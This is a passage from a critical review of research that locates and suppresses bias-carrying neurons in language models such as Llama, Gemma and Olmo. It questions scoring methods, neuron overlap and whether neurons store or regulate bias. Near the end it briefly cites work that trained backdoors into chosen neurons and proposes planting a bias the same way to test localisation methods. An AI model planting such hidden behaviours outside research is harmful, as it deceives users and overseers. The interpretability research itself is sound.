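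The choice of questions also makes any intervention look more effective. The score is a weighted average over the 150 stereotypes on which the unaltered model was most biased, so even an edit that only reshuffled the model's answers would tend to bring these extreme cases closer to zero. Suppressing the entropy neurons, which serves as a partial control, lowered the score by only 1% to 20%.

Finding the IG² neurons took 9 to 13 GPU-hours per model. For Llama, this is about 7 seconds per prompt, far too little time to move each of its 459,000 neurons along a separate path. Many neurons must therefore have shared a path.

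The researchers also ran the search separately for each language and compared the top 500 neurons. English and Chinese shared 31% of them in Llama, 21% in Gemma and 17% in Olmo. Pairs with Filipino shared fewer, as little as 7% in one case, which the researchers attribute to how little Filipino was in the models' training data. The overlap may also be lower because the Filipino prompts covered only gender and sexual orientation, while the prompts in other languages covered seven types of bias. Even 7% is far more than the roughly 0.1% that random sets would share.

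Different types of bias shared between 11% and 81% of their neurons, more than different languages did. Liu and colleagues had found almost no overlap between different biases in BERT, but they selected about ten neurons at a time instead of 500.

The overlap may be high because some of these neurons affect the model's confidence in general. Suppose a neuron raises the probability of "Women" from 0.30 to 0.45 and of "Men" from 0.10 to 0.15. The gap grows from 0.20 to 0.30, so IG² counts the neuron as biased, even though "Women" is still three times as likely as "Men". Such a neuron would appear in the results for many types of bias, and suppressing it could easily harm ordinary answers. A measure based on the ratio, like the one in the causal mediation study, would not count the neuron as biased.

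### Whether the neurons store bias or regulate it

A neuron could contribute to bias in two ways. It might store a stereotype, such as a link between nurses and women, and add it to the output whenever the subject comes up. Or it might regulate how strongly the model expresses associations stored elsewhere. Zeroing a neuron that stores a stereotype should remove that stereotype and leave others unchanged. Zeroing a neuron that regulates expression could strengthen or weaken many stereotypes at once.

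*Fairness Pruning* argues that the neurons regulate bias rather than store it. The researchers reason that if the neurons stored bias, zeroing them should lower the scores on both ambiguous and unambiguous questions, but in six of eight experiments on the smaller Llama model, the two scores moved in opposite directions. The researchers also take the weak effect of removing the highest-scoring neuron as a sign that the rest of a redundant system compensated.

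Neither observation rules out that the neurons store stereotypes. Because the score is unsigned, it would select both neurons that store stereotypes and neurons that store information contradicting them, and removing them together could move bias either way. A single neuron might have little effect because several others store the same association. The six opposite movements were also all smaller than half a point.

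The IG² results are more consistent, probably because the method selects only neurons that widen the gap. *Fairness Pruning* describes similar work by Voria and colleagues on BERT models, in which zeroing one to three neurons per stereotype reliably made the stereotyped answer less likely. This would happen if those neurons stored the stereotype, but also if they regulated bias by amplifying it. Checking whether different biases share neurons might be more informative, since a stored stereotype should involve its own neurons, while a regulator should appear for many biases. On this point, the evidence from BERT favours storage, and the evidence from the newer models favours regulation or general effects on confidence.

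A clearer test would select neurons by the sign of their effect on the output and then suppress only those that push towards one stereotype, such as the one about nurses. If the model's other stereotypes stayed the same, storage would be the better explanation. *Fairness Pruning* describes a planned step in this direction, using pairs of prompts where the one that leads to the biased response is known beforehand.

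### Why there is no known correct answer

Xiao and colleagues had trained backdoors into chosen neurons, so they could measure localisation directly. None of the bias studies described here has a comparable list of responsible neurons. The models learned their biases from ordinary data, so there is no record of which weights changed as a result, and no unbiased copy of the same model to compare with.

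Bias is also harder to define than a backdoor, which has one unwanted output, because people can disagree about which effects of gender on a model's answers are unwanted. Li and colleagues point out that equal rates of positive predictions and equalised odds usually conflict, so RUNNER has to optimise them separately. A neuron that widens the gap on one measure may narrow it on the other, in which case a single list of responsible neurons could not be correct for both.

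Researchers therefore have to judge a choice of neurons by the effect of changing those neurons. But the tests of SHARPEN and AtPatch showed that bias can also fall when a method adjusts random neurons or none.

Researchers could plant a bias in the same way as a backdoor, by training only a chosen set of neurons on data with skewed labels. They would then know which neurons carry the bias and could test which scores find them. But a planted bias would probably be easier to separate from the rest of the network than a natural one, so a method that passed this test could still fail on natural biases.
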